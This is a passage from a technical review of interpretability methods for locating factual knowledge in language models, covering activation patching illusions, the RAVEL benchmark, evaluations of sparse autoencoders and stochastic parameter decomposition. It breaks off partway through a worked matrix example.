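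An edit can change a fact at a layer that doesn't store it, because each layer only adds to the running sum in the residual stream. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 supply most of the evidence for "Spain" and that layer 6 doesn't store the fact. An edit at layer 6 can still work by adding a vector towards "Sweden" that is large enough to outweigh what those layers add later. It could also work by changing the representation of the university so that later layers retrieve something else. Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

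They don't regard this as a full explanation. Later layers need suitable input from earlier ones, and they cite evidence that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact, based on the opposite premise that changing the order of layers makes little difference.

A successful edit at a layer is weak evidence that the fact is stored there. If a method locates a fact in layer 6 and ROME can change the fact there, the edit would probably have worked at layer 13 too. Hase and colleagues suggest that finding where the model's states carry information about the answer, as causal tracing does, is a different problem from finding where a researcher can best change that answer. Causal tracing may therefore be right about where the information is, even though it doesn't help researchers choose where to edit.

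### A patch can create the pathway it seems to find

An interchange intervention that replaces a component's whole output has an advantage over an edit, because it uses only values that the model produced itself. But many methods identify a feature with a single direction in a component's activations, and testing this means replacing only the activation's position along that direction. Makelov and colleagues show that this can create an activation that the model never produces by itself.

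Let $h_C$ be the activation on the Colosseum prompt, $h_E$ the activation on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and $v$ a direction of length 1. Patching along $v$ gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_C + (v^{\top}h_E - v^{\top}h_C)\,v$$

Suppose a component's activation has only two coordinates. The horizontal coordinate is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but it has no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The vertical coordinate is 0 for both landmarks, but a positive value would make the model answer "Paris". They call this direction dormant. The component plays no part in choosing between the two cities, because the horizontal coordinate has no effect and the vertical one is the same for both landmarks.

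The diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ combines the two. The projections of $h_E$ and $h_C$ onto it differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1,1)$ to the Colosseum's activation:

| What the patch copies from the Eiffel Tower run | Patched activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | Rome |
| Horizontal coordinate | (1, 0) | Rome |
| Vertical coordinate | (−1, 0) | Rome |
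| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | Rome |
| Position along the diagonal | (0, 1) | Paris |

Because the landmarks differ along the ignored coordinate, the patch has moved the activation along the influential one. A researcher who patched only along the diagonal would conclude that this direction encodes the landmark's city, but the patch itself activated a pathway that neither prompt uses.

MLP layers have many dimensions available for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions, which its second weight matrix maps to 768. The matrix's nullspace, the set of directions that have no effect on the MLP's output, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. The directions at right angles to the nullspace form the rowspace. If the residual stream carries information past an MLP, the MLP's hidden activation will usually vary with that information, including in the nullspace.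 Makelov and colleagues therefore argue that a misleading direction is likely to exist in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even when the MLP does nothing for the task.

They looked for these directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as desired. For factual recall, they trained directions in an MLP's hidden activation on pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knows, for example to make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The patches changed the answers, but the effect disappeared when they kept only the rowspace part of the direction. Replacing the entire hidden activation also had a negligible effect.

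Makelov and colleagues give more detailed figures for another task, in which GPT-2 small is given a sentence that introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". They measured how much each patch reduced the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

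| Place of the patch | Trained direction | Rowspace part only | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden activation | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream behaves as one would expect of a real feature. It works about as well without its disconnected part, and replacing the whole activation has a similar effect. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later in the model, so that row uses the directions that three important attention heads read. The residual stream is also a safer place to patch because all information at a token has to pass through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch.

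The same geometry may explain why ROME works in layers that don't store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that an intervention along one direction can closely imitate a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the nullspace part of that direction, rewrite scores fell below 0.001. They don't count this against ROME as an editing method, because an edit is allowed to create a new pathway. However, a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

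### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores (its nullspace), so a faithful description of a representation can include those directions. If they are right, researchers who treat dependence on the nullspace as a sign of error will reject good explanations.

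Wu and colleagues use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. For an input $x$, its hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3 = x$, so only the third unit carries the signal to the output. Patching that unit's value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the rowspace part of the unit's direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and when Wu and colleagues patch with that vector, the output reaches only 1.8. The test therefore seems to classify the third unit as an illusion, even though it carries the signal.

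This result depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1, and after rescaling, the patch gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but the arithmetic shows that rescaling weakens it. The toy example still can't settle the matter for either side. The network has a single output, so its rowspace contains only one direction, and the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory also passes the rescaled test.

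The disagreement about what counts as a real part is harder to resolve. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe their MLP as containing two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, and that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the "illusory" direction look like the real one. They consider the cancelling account unlikely in language models. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which suggests that the direction's existence depends little on what the MLP learned. It would also be surprising if every MLP that information passes by helped use it. These are good reasons to doubt that most such directions are real parts, although they can't rule out every one.

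Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. In the task with names, patching the MLP direction made the model predict the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would cut the logit gap by about 50% without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one of them can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the prediction.

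For factual recall, the patches did change the predictions, but Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer and would probably fail on new facts. This criticism is fair for factual recall, but the task with names is open only to the other objection, because its test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from those in training.

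Both groups' arguments count against the same kind of evidence. If a researcher searches for a direction and reports that patching it changes the model's answer for Woods from golf to basketball, Makelov and colleagues would suspect a dormant pathway and Wu and colleagues would suspect overfitting. The researcher can check for overfitting by training on many athletes and testing on others. To check for a dormant pathway, the researcher can patch the whole component and the rowspace part separately, or look for the direction in the residual stream.

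### Controls

Even a large effect means little without a baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a proposed part reduces the probability of "golf" from 0.80 to 0.20. That effect is unremarkable if 30 out of 100 randomly chosen parts of the same size have one as large, but unusually large if none of them does.

Random parts of "the same size" should come from the same layer, be active on the same prompt and change the activation about as much when removed as the part being tested. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, nearly all of them inactive on any one prompt, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Almost any active feature would therefore look special next to a random sample from the whole dictionary. For a direction, the equivalent control is a patch of the same length along a random direction.

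If the method found its part of the model by searching, the control needs the same search. A direction that DAS has optimised to change an answer will easily outperform a random direction. Makelov and colleagues' experiment with random MLP weights is a better comparison, because it applies the search to a layer that can't have learned the fact. For edits, Hase and colleagues' results suggest a similar control, which is to repeat the edit in layers the method did not choose.

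A researcher also has to check neighbouring facts, such as Bryant's sport and Woods's birthplace, and unrelated facts. Checking unrelated facts can reveal general damage to recall, but Meng and colleagues' tests of MEND showed that it can't replace checking neighbouring ones.

It also helps to measure changes in probability and not just changes in the top answer. Hase and colleagues score a neighbouring subject by how much the probability $p$ of the inserted false object changes:

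$$\text{neighbourhood score} = 1 - \frac{|p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}|}{0.5 + |p_{\text{before}} - 0.5|}$$

A score of 1 means no change and 0 means the largest possible change. Suppose an edit makes the model place Paris in Sweden and also raises the probability of "Sweden" for Marseille from 0.01 to 0.21. Marseille's score is then about 0.80, even though the model may still answer "France".

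All of these prompts ask for a single word, and a model can pass them and still write worse text. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the side effects of interventions on longer answers. They gave four language models open-ended prompts and used SAEs and three other interpretability methods to steer the answers towards topics such as coffee or San Francisco. They recorded how often the topic appeared and had another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, rate the coherence of the text. They also computed the text's perplexity, which is high when Llama-3.1-8B assigns the text a low probability. The interventions often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

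In a test on known facts, a researcher can measure the model's own perplexity on ordinary text before and after the intervention. If perplexity rises sharply, "golf" may have become less likely because the intervention damaged the model generally. The strength of the intervention matters because a strong enough push in almost any direction will break the model. Bhalla and colleagues compare methods at equal distances between the original and the altered activation. A test on known facts can use the same approach by increasing the strength gradually and recording whether "golf" becomes less likely well before the control answers and the perplexity on ordinary text get worse.

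## Can a method separate the different facts about one entity?

Checking a few neighbouring facts is enough for a single edit, but comparing interpretability methods takes many facts and a common score. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL for this purpose. The name stands for Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models, and the benchmark tests whether a method can find a part of the model that carries one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without carrying the others. It covers five types of entity:

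| Type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical object | 563 | biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

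Some of these attributes aren't facts in the usual sense. An occupation has no correct gender, for example, so Huang and colleagues only check that the model chooses a pronoun for it consistently.

RAVEL has two kinds of prompts. Attribute prompts leave one attribute for the model to fill in, either in a sentence ("Paris is in the continent of") or in a blank field of a data record. Some also include worked examples. Entity prompts, which come from Wikipedia, mention an entity without leaving an attribute to fill in, as in "Tokyo is a large city".

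For their tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Huang and colleagues kept the 2,800 entities and the prompt templates on which the model was most accurate. Its accuracy on these averaged 94% to 97%, depending on the type of entity. Because the model has to be accurate about an entity across many templates, an entity is unlikely to be kept because of lucky guesses. But the selection doesn't check for shortcuts, so a city could still be kept if the model inferred its country from a Spanish-sounding name.

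### Swapping the country of Paris

Suppose a method produces a candidate "country" feature. Researchers run the model on prompts about Paris, but set this feature to the value it has when the model processes "Tokyo is a large city". This is called an interchange intervention, or swap. The table shows the correct result and two others that require no understanding of the model.

| Question about Paris | Required answer | If the swap changes nothing | If the swap changes everything |
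|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | France | Japan |
| Continent | Europe | Europe | Asia |
| Language | French | French | Japanese |

Let $E$ be the entity in the prompt (Paris) and $E'$ the entity that supplies the new value (Tokyo). For a feature that supposedly carries attribute $A$, Huang and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = P(\text{answer about } A \text{ is } A_{E'})$$

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B \neq A} P(\text{answer about } B \text{ is } B_{E})$$

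$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\right]$$

where $k$ is the number of attributes and $P$ is the proportion of test cases. Cause measures how often the target attribute changes to the new entity's value. Iso, short for isolation, measures how often the other attributes stay the same.

A perfect feature scores 1 on both Cause and Iso. A swap that changes nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so its Disentangle score is 0.5. A swap that changes everything reverses those two values and also scores 0.5, as does any mixture of the two. For example, a method that changed everything in 30% of cases and nothing in the rest would have a Cause of 0.3 and an Iso of 0.7. A Disentangle score is therefore evidence of separation only if it is above 0.5.

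Even a baseline of 0.5 is too low when the two entities share attributes. Paris and Madrid are both in Europe, so a "continent" swap between them succeeds even if it does nothing. If a proportion $s$ of the pairs share the target attribute, a method that changes nothing scores $(1+s)/2$, which is 0.7 when $s = 0.4$.

Swaps can also score below 0.5. When Huang and colleagues replaced the model's whole vector at the last token of the entity's name, the score was about 0.4. One likely reason is that other tokens and layers also carry information about the original entity, so the model sometimes gives an answer that fits neither city.

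### Supervised methods did best in the original tests

Huang and colleagues applied every method to the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. They tested each method on entities that were not in its training data and, separately, on new prompts about entities that were. The table gives the Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over the five types of entity. "Neurons" in the table are the individual coordinates of the residual stream vector.

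| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | directions along which activations vary most, picked by a classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | SAE features, picked by a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | directions that help a linear classifier predict the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
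| Binary masking (DBM) | neurons, trained to raise Cause | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task DBM | neurons, trained to raise Cause and Iso | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | directions, trained to raise Cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS (MDAS) | directions, trained to raise Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The order isn't surprising, because the four methods at the bottom were trained on the same kind of swaps that the test uses, while the SAE learned its features without any labels. DAS and DBM had the same kind of training, so the difference between them shows that directions spread over many neurons separate attributes better than sets of single neurons do. The task is hard, as even MDAS was only 10 to 16 points above the score for changing nothing.

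These averages combine very different failures. For the language of new cities, the SAE changed the answer as required in just 5% of swaps and left the other attributes alone in 92%, so it scored about 48% by changing almost nothing. For the country, it changed the answer as required in 70% of swaps but preserved the other attributes in only 40%. MDAS did separate the attributes of new cities, with a Cause of 57% and an Iso of 90%. On new verbs, however, its Cause was 9% and its Iso 90%, so it changed almost nothing, as the SAE did for language.

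Verbs may be a poor test of separation. Cities share countries and continents, so a method can learn from Osaka what "in Japan" looks like and apply that to Tokyo. But each verb has its own definition and past tense, so a feature that carried an unfamiliar verb's past tense would more or less have to identify the verb, and would then carry its definition too.

The SAE's low score also doesn't show that SAEs in general do badly at this task. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 100,000 sentences per entity type and picked its features with a linear classifier. A classifier finds features that predict a city's language, but the model may not use those features to answer. An SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly, whereas the other methods can convert an activation into their features and back without loss.

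### Should country and continent be separable?

RAVEL's answer key can seem wrong for some pairs of attributes. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, so a model that derives the continent from the country would change both answers when a researcher swaps the country. RAVEL would count the change of continent as a failure of isolation, even if the method had found the right feature.

Researchers who test model editing often use the opposite answer key. The RippleEdits benchmark checks whether an edit to one fact carries over to the facts that follow from it. An edit that moved Paris to Japan but left it in Europe would look incomplete on RippleEdits and ideal on RAVEL. Both keys are consistent, but they fit different mechanisms. RAVEL's key fits a model that looks up a city's country and continent separately, while RippleEdits' key fits a model that derives the continent from the country.

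Huang and colleagues concede that a model may not keep two attributes fully apart. They reply that a method has to be faithful to the model to succeed, so it is reasonable to prefer whichever faithful method separates the attributes more. If no method can separate a pair, that is also a finding about how the model organises its knowledge.

The weakest part of the reply is its assumption that methods are faithful, since the benchmark should help establish whether they are. MDAS trains its directions to change the country and keep the continent. Those directions might produce this result even if the model normally derives one attribute from the other, by using dormant pathways like the ones Makelov and colleagues found. The risk is smaller in the residual stream than in an MLP, but a high score doesn't rule it out.

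The results give some support to the idea that failures can be informative. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but they could separate language from continent. The methods had different training objectives, so the shared pattern suggests that the difficulty comes from the model. However, all five used one layer of the residual stream at one token, so they may all miss the same information. Separation also depends on the layer. For the country feature that MDAS found, isolation rose from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16 of 32.

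Other pairs overlap because of how the answers are written. RAVEL's time zones usually begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so a model probably can't fully separate a city's time zone from its continent. Attributes that don't imply each other are safer for comparing methods, such as Tiger Woods's sport and birthplace. He could have played basketball and still been born in California.

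### An early test on GPT-2 small

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested whether four of the publicly available SAEs for GPT-2 small separate a city's country from its continent. The model was weak, so they gave it five worked examples before each question. They kept the 40 cities that had one-token names and for which the model knew both the country and the continent. Pairing each city with all 40 gives 1,600 swaps per attribute.

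For each set of candidate features, they trained a mask that selects which ones to swap. This is fairer to SAEs than choosing features with a classifier, because they trained the mask on the effects of the swaps. They used neurons as a baseline and DAS directions as an upper reference. One SAE came from OpenAI, one from the researcher Joseph Bloom and two from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent.

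| Candidate features | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, trained on the model's output | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE, trained on output and later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

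Chaudhary and Geiger concluded that the SAEs struggled to match neurons and that none came close to DAS. The neuron baseline may also be weaker than it looks. In layer 1, the country mask swapped 89% of the neurons, which changed the country as required in 96% of cases but preserved the continent in only 46%. The continent mask swapped 12% of the neurons, which preserved the country in 97% of cases but changed the continent as required in 48%.

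Swapping everything in one test and nothing in the other would give roughly this result if a little under half of the pairs share a continent. With a share of 45%, both strategies would score 72.5%. The OpenAI SAE's accuracies follow the same pattern, so its "match" with the neurons may mean that neither separates the two attributes.

Some of the SAEs failed for a different reason, since no choice of features can pass the test if the SAE's copy of the activation has already lost the fact. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activation with the Bloom SAE's copy and swapped nothing, GPT-2 small kept only about half of its knowledge of these cities. With the OpenAI SAE, it kept 95%. The second Apollo SAE left the model with almost no knowledge of the cities in layer 1, and it is hard to explain why the model still gave the required country in over 80% of the swaps.

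The DAS scores show that a linear method can separate country from continent for these cities, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-2 small represents the two separately in general. The test used new pairs of the same cities, and 40 vectors in a 768-dimensional space are easy to separate in almost any way.

### RAVEL in newer benchmarks

These SAEs and GPT-2 small are now mainly of historical interest. Karvonen and colleagues included RAVEL in SAEBench, where they evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. They tested facts about cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). For each SAE, they trained a mask on 7,000 swaps to raise both Cause and Iso, then tested it on 3,000 others.

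Matryoshka SAEs did best in the range of sparsity that researchers usually aim for, 20 to 200 features active at a time. These SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once, so that the smaller ones have to capture broad concepts. Scores tended to rise with the number of active features, and the best results came from SAEs with over 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that sparser SAEs have to combine several concepts in one feature. Another possibility is that less sparse SAEs reconstruct the model's activations more accurately and give the mask more features to select from. In either case, researchers should compare SAEs at the same sparsity, because otherwise a higher score may only reflect more active features.

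As an upper reference, Karvonen and colleagues trained both the directions and the mask on swaps and scored 0.87. Mueller and colleagues also included RAVEL in MIB and found similar results. Across MIB's tests of methods for locating a variable such as a city's country, supervised DAS did best and SAE features did no better than neurons.

Supervision doesn't guarantee a meaningful result, though. If a trained feature takes almost the same value for every city, swapping in Tokyo's value is hardly different from swapping in Cairo's, although some answers will still be right by coincidence. Checking the answers as well as the score helps catch this problem. If swaps from many cities all produce the same country, the method hasn't found a country feature.

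The mask also limits what an SAE's score means. The SAE learns its features without labels, but the mask learns which features to use from thousands of labelled swaps. A good score shows that some set of features, possibly a large one, can change one attribute without changing the others. It doesn't show that the SAE has a single feature for "country", or that the mask found every feature involved. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few features can be enough to change an answer even if the concept is spread over many.

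### Is the score reliable?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's metrics, including RAVEL. It ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. RAVEL's Disentangle score averaged 0.706, with a standard deviation of 0.001, or 0.2% of the score. Its Cause score varied far more, averaging 0.676 with a standard deviation of 0.019, or 2.8%. A difference between two SAEs with one run each therefore has to reach 0.004 in Disentangle, or 0.075 in Cause, to be reliable.

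It may seem odd that an average is so much steadier than its parts. Iso had a mean of 0.736 and a standard deviation of 0.018. If Cause and Iso varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.019^2 + 0.018^2} \approx 0.013$$

which is 13 times the observed value. Cause and Iso must therefore move in opposite directions, almost exactly cancelling out. The likely reason is that each run's mask settles on a different compromise between changing the target and preserving the rest. Disentangle is a stable measure of how good the compromise is, but one run says little about how a particular SAE balances the two.

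Chanin also checked whether the metrics can distinguish between SAEs. He trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three training seeds for each. Only seven of the 34 metrics, including Disentangle, clearly reflected the setting and not just chance, and four of those seven measured how well the SAE copies activations. On Cause, a different version scored best for each training seed.

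In another test, he shuffled an SAE's output directions so that each feature wrote another feature's direction. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to predict a concept, gave the damaged SAE 0.857 and the original 0.858. RAVEL's score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. This is an important advantage of testing with interventions, because a metric based only on when features are active can't detect that they have the wrong effect. RAVEL's score fell below 0.5 because the damaged SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activation, and the model then often stops giving the correct answer to every question about Paris, including those the swap shouldn't affect.

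None of this shows that an SAE with a higher Disentangle score has found more of the model's real features. Chanin could check this for some other metrics by using synthetic activations with known features, but RAVEL requires a real language model that answers questions. One of those other metrics, SCR, ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones on the synthetic data. It is unknown whether RAVEL would make similar mistakes.

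### Comparing SAEs with partly random ones

If an SAE's score depends on what it has learned about the model, an SAE with random features should do much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with SAEs in which they fixed or restricted one component:

- In a frozen decoder, the output directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
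- In a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each feature is active stay random, apart from a threshold.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, each output direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction has to stay at or above 0.8.

They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs in "causal editing", scoring 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL's Disentangle metric, computed as in SAEBench. However, the claim holds only for the soft-frozen decoder. Among BatchTopK SAEs, fully trained versions with at least 160 active features scored between 0.72 and 0.74, while versions with a fully frozen component scored between 0.57 and 0.63. The table compares these results with the other scores for Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs differ in size and training, so small differences between studies mean little.

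| Source of the features | Disentangle |
|---|---|
| Directions and mask trained on swaps (Karvonen and colleagues) | 0.87 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, 320 active features (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.78 |
| Fully trained BatchTopK SAE (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.72–0.74 |
| Published SAE with 65,000 features (Chanin) | 0.71 |
| Frozen encoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.57–0.62 |
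| Perfect copy, no swap, no shared attributes (by arithmetic) | 0.50 |
| Encoder and decoder both random (Chanin) | 0.29 |

A soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. The learned part of each direction can then be up to three quarters as long as the random part and can point anywhere in the remaining 2,303 dimensions. The encoder is free to learn. This baseline may do well because it has learned a good deal rather than because RAVEL gives high scores to random features.

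Even so, the result weakens the case for treating an SAE's directions as the model's own. A soft-frozen SAE has to stay close to its random starting point, so two with different starting points would have very different directions. If both score as well as a fully trained SAE, we can't tell from a score of 0.73 which set of directions the model uses, if any.

The frozen baselines are one form of the control that any search needs, because the mask has the same opportunity to find useful features in a partly random SAE as in a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a new type of SAE should clearly beat these baselines before its score counts as evidence of real features. To support a claim about Paris and France, a researcher would train the same mask on a soft-frozen SAE with the same number of active features and report Cause and Iso for both SAEs, averaged over several seeds.

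## Can a decomposition of the weights find a single fact?

The methods compared on RAVEL look for facts in a model's activations. In November 2025, Christensen and Smith looked for them in the weights instead. They decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". In the first MLP layer, they found two subcomponents for Bryant and one for Woods. Suppressing them made the correct sport much less likely and left other facts largely unaffected. The subcomponents evidently matter for the two answers, but they may help the model recognise the names rather than store each athlete's sport. The published experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations.

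### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced the method that Christensen and Smith used. In its predecessor, every part was as large as the whole network, which made the method too expensive for anything but tiny models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses rank-1 subcomponents of single weight matrices, and each training step works as follows:

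1. Write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of subcomponents $u_c v_c^{\top}$. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Christensen and Smith allowed 768 per matrix.

2. For each subcomponent and each token, use a small neural network to predict a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that one can remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the model's output. A value of 1 means that all of it has to stay.

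3. Draw a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and compute a mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}$$

4. Run the model with $W'$ in place of $W$, compare its output with the original model's, and adjust the subcomponents and the importance networks.

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1, so it stays at full strength. If the importance is 0.4, the mask can be anywhere between 0.4 and 1, and if it is 0, anywhere between 0 and 1.

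Training minimises a weighted sum of losses, of which these are the most important:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_l \Big\| W^l - \sum_c u_c^l v_c^{l\top} \Big\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x \mid W'),\, f(x \mid W)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = \sum_l \sum_c |g_c^l(x)|^p$$

Here $l$ runs over the weight matrices, $N$ is the number of weights in the model, and $f(x \mid W)$ is the model's output for the input $x$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. The faithfulness loss makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights. The reconstruction loss makes the masked model give the same output as the original. Both losses could be zero if every subcomponent had an importance of 1, but the decomposition would then explain nothing,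 so the minimality loss pushes the importances towards zero.

Random masks can expose two subcomponents that cancel each other out, because they usually leave the two at different strengths, which changes the output. Setting all the unimportant subcomponents to zero at once would be simpler, but it would miss such a pair, since removing both changes nothing even though removing either one alone would change the output.

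In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy models with known mechanisms, and it recovered the mechanisms in all of them. Christensen and Smith added a small transformer with two attention layers to these tests. Its input contains a special token twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and the model has to output whichever token followed the first occurrence. The first layer has to record the preceding token at the following token's position, and the second layer has to attend from the final special token to that position.

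SPD found this circuit. Five of the six matrices examined used a single subcomponent each, at the expected positions. The sixth used 11, probably because it has to convey which of 128 possible tokens to output. The decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's (a divergence of 0.0001). Its attention pattern matched the original's well in the second layer (0.002) but much less well in the first (0.385). So even with a circuit this simple, the decomposed model could match the original's output without matching every step.

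### How a decomposition can cheat

Two sentences use only a small part of GPT-2, so a decomposition can rearrange many of the other weights without affecting either output. Christensen and Smith often saw SPD build a simpler mechanism in these unused weights instead of isolating the one that the model uses. In their example, a decomposition trained only on "Tiger Woods plays golf" could place a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" directly into the residual stream. The subcomponents in all the other layers could then have an importance of zero.

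The faithfulness loss doesn't rule this out, because subcomponents can cancel. If the original last layer adds nothing to the logit for "golf", the decomposition can split this zero into one subcomponent that adds 10 and another that subtracts 10, which still gives the correct sum. If the first has an importance of 1 and the second an importance of 0, the random mask will usually weaken the second. With a mask of 0.3, for example, the layer adds 7 to the logit. The cheat fails only when the mask is close to 1, so a loss averaged over random masks discourages cheating but may not eliminate it.

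A larger dataset helps, because subcomponents that always write "golf" would produce large errors on every other sentence. Christensen and Smith wanted to keep the dataset small, so they introduced partial losses instead. At each step, they randomly select a set of layers $\mathcal{M}$, replace only those with their masked subcomponents, and leave the original weights everywhere else:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{partial}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x \mid W'^{\,l} \text{ for } l \in \mathcal{M},\; W^l \text{ for } l \notin \mathcal{M}),\; f(x \mid W)\big)$$

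If the selection leaves out the last layer, it excludes the subcomponents that write "golf". The other layers then have to produce the answer, and they can't if the decomposition has discarded their part of the mechanism. If the selection contains only the last layer, the original layers before it already provide the evidence for "golf", and the subcomponents that write "golf" add more, which distorts the probabilities.

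Christensen and Smith gave each partial loss a weight of 10 and each of the other reconstruction losses a weight of 0.1, so the partial losses dominated. They argue that this severely limits cheating, but they don't measure how much remains.

### Suppressing a subcomponent in the original model

Their main experiment has some protection of its own, because they test each subcomponent by changing the original weights. They scale its write direction $u$ and read direction $v$ to length 1, call the results $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{v}$, and compute

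$$s_k = \hat{u}_k^{\top} W \hat{v}_k, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W - \left(s_1 \hat{u}_1 \hat{v}_1^{\top} + \dots + s_r \hat{u}_r \hat{v}_r^{\top}\right)$$

where $r$ is the number of subcomponents that they suppress. The number $s_k$ is how strongly the original matrix writes along $\hat{u}_k$ when its input points along $\hat{v}_k$. The formula removes exactly that much.

Consider an invented matrix with two inputs and two outputs:

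$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{v} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{u} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let $\hat{v}$ be the activation at "Bryant", and let the first output push the model towards "basketball". The original matrix turns $\hat{v}$ into $(2.6,\ 2.2)$, so $\hat{u}^{\top} W \hat{v} = 2.6$ and the new matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - 2.6 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.44 & -1.08 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

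The table shows its effect on three inputs.

| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
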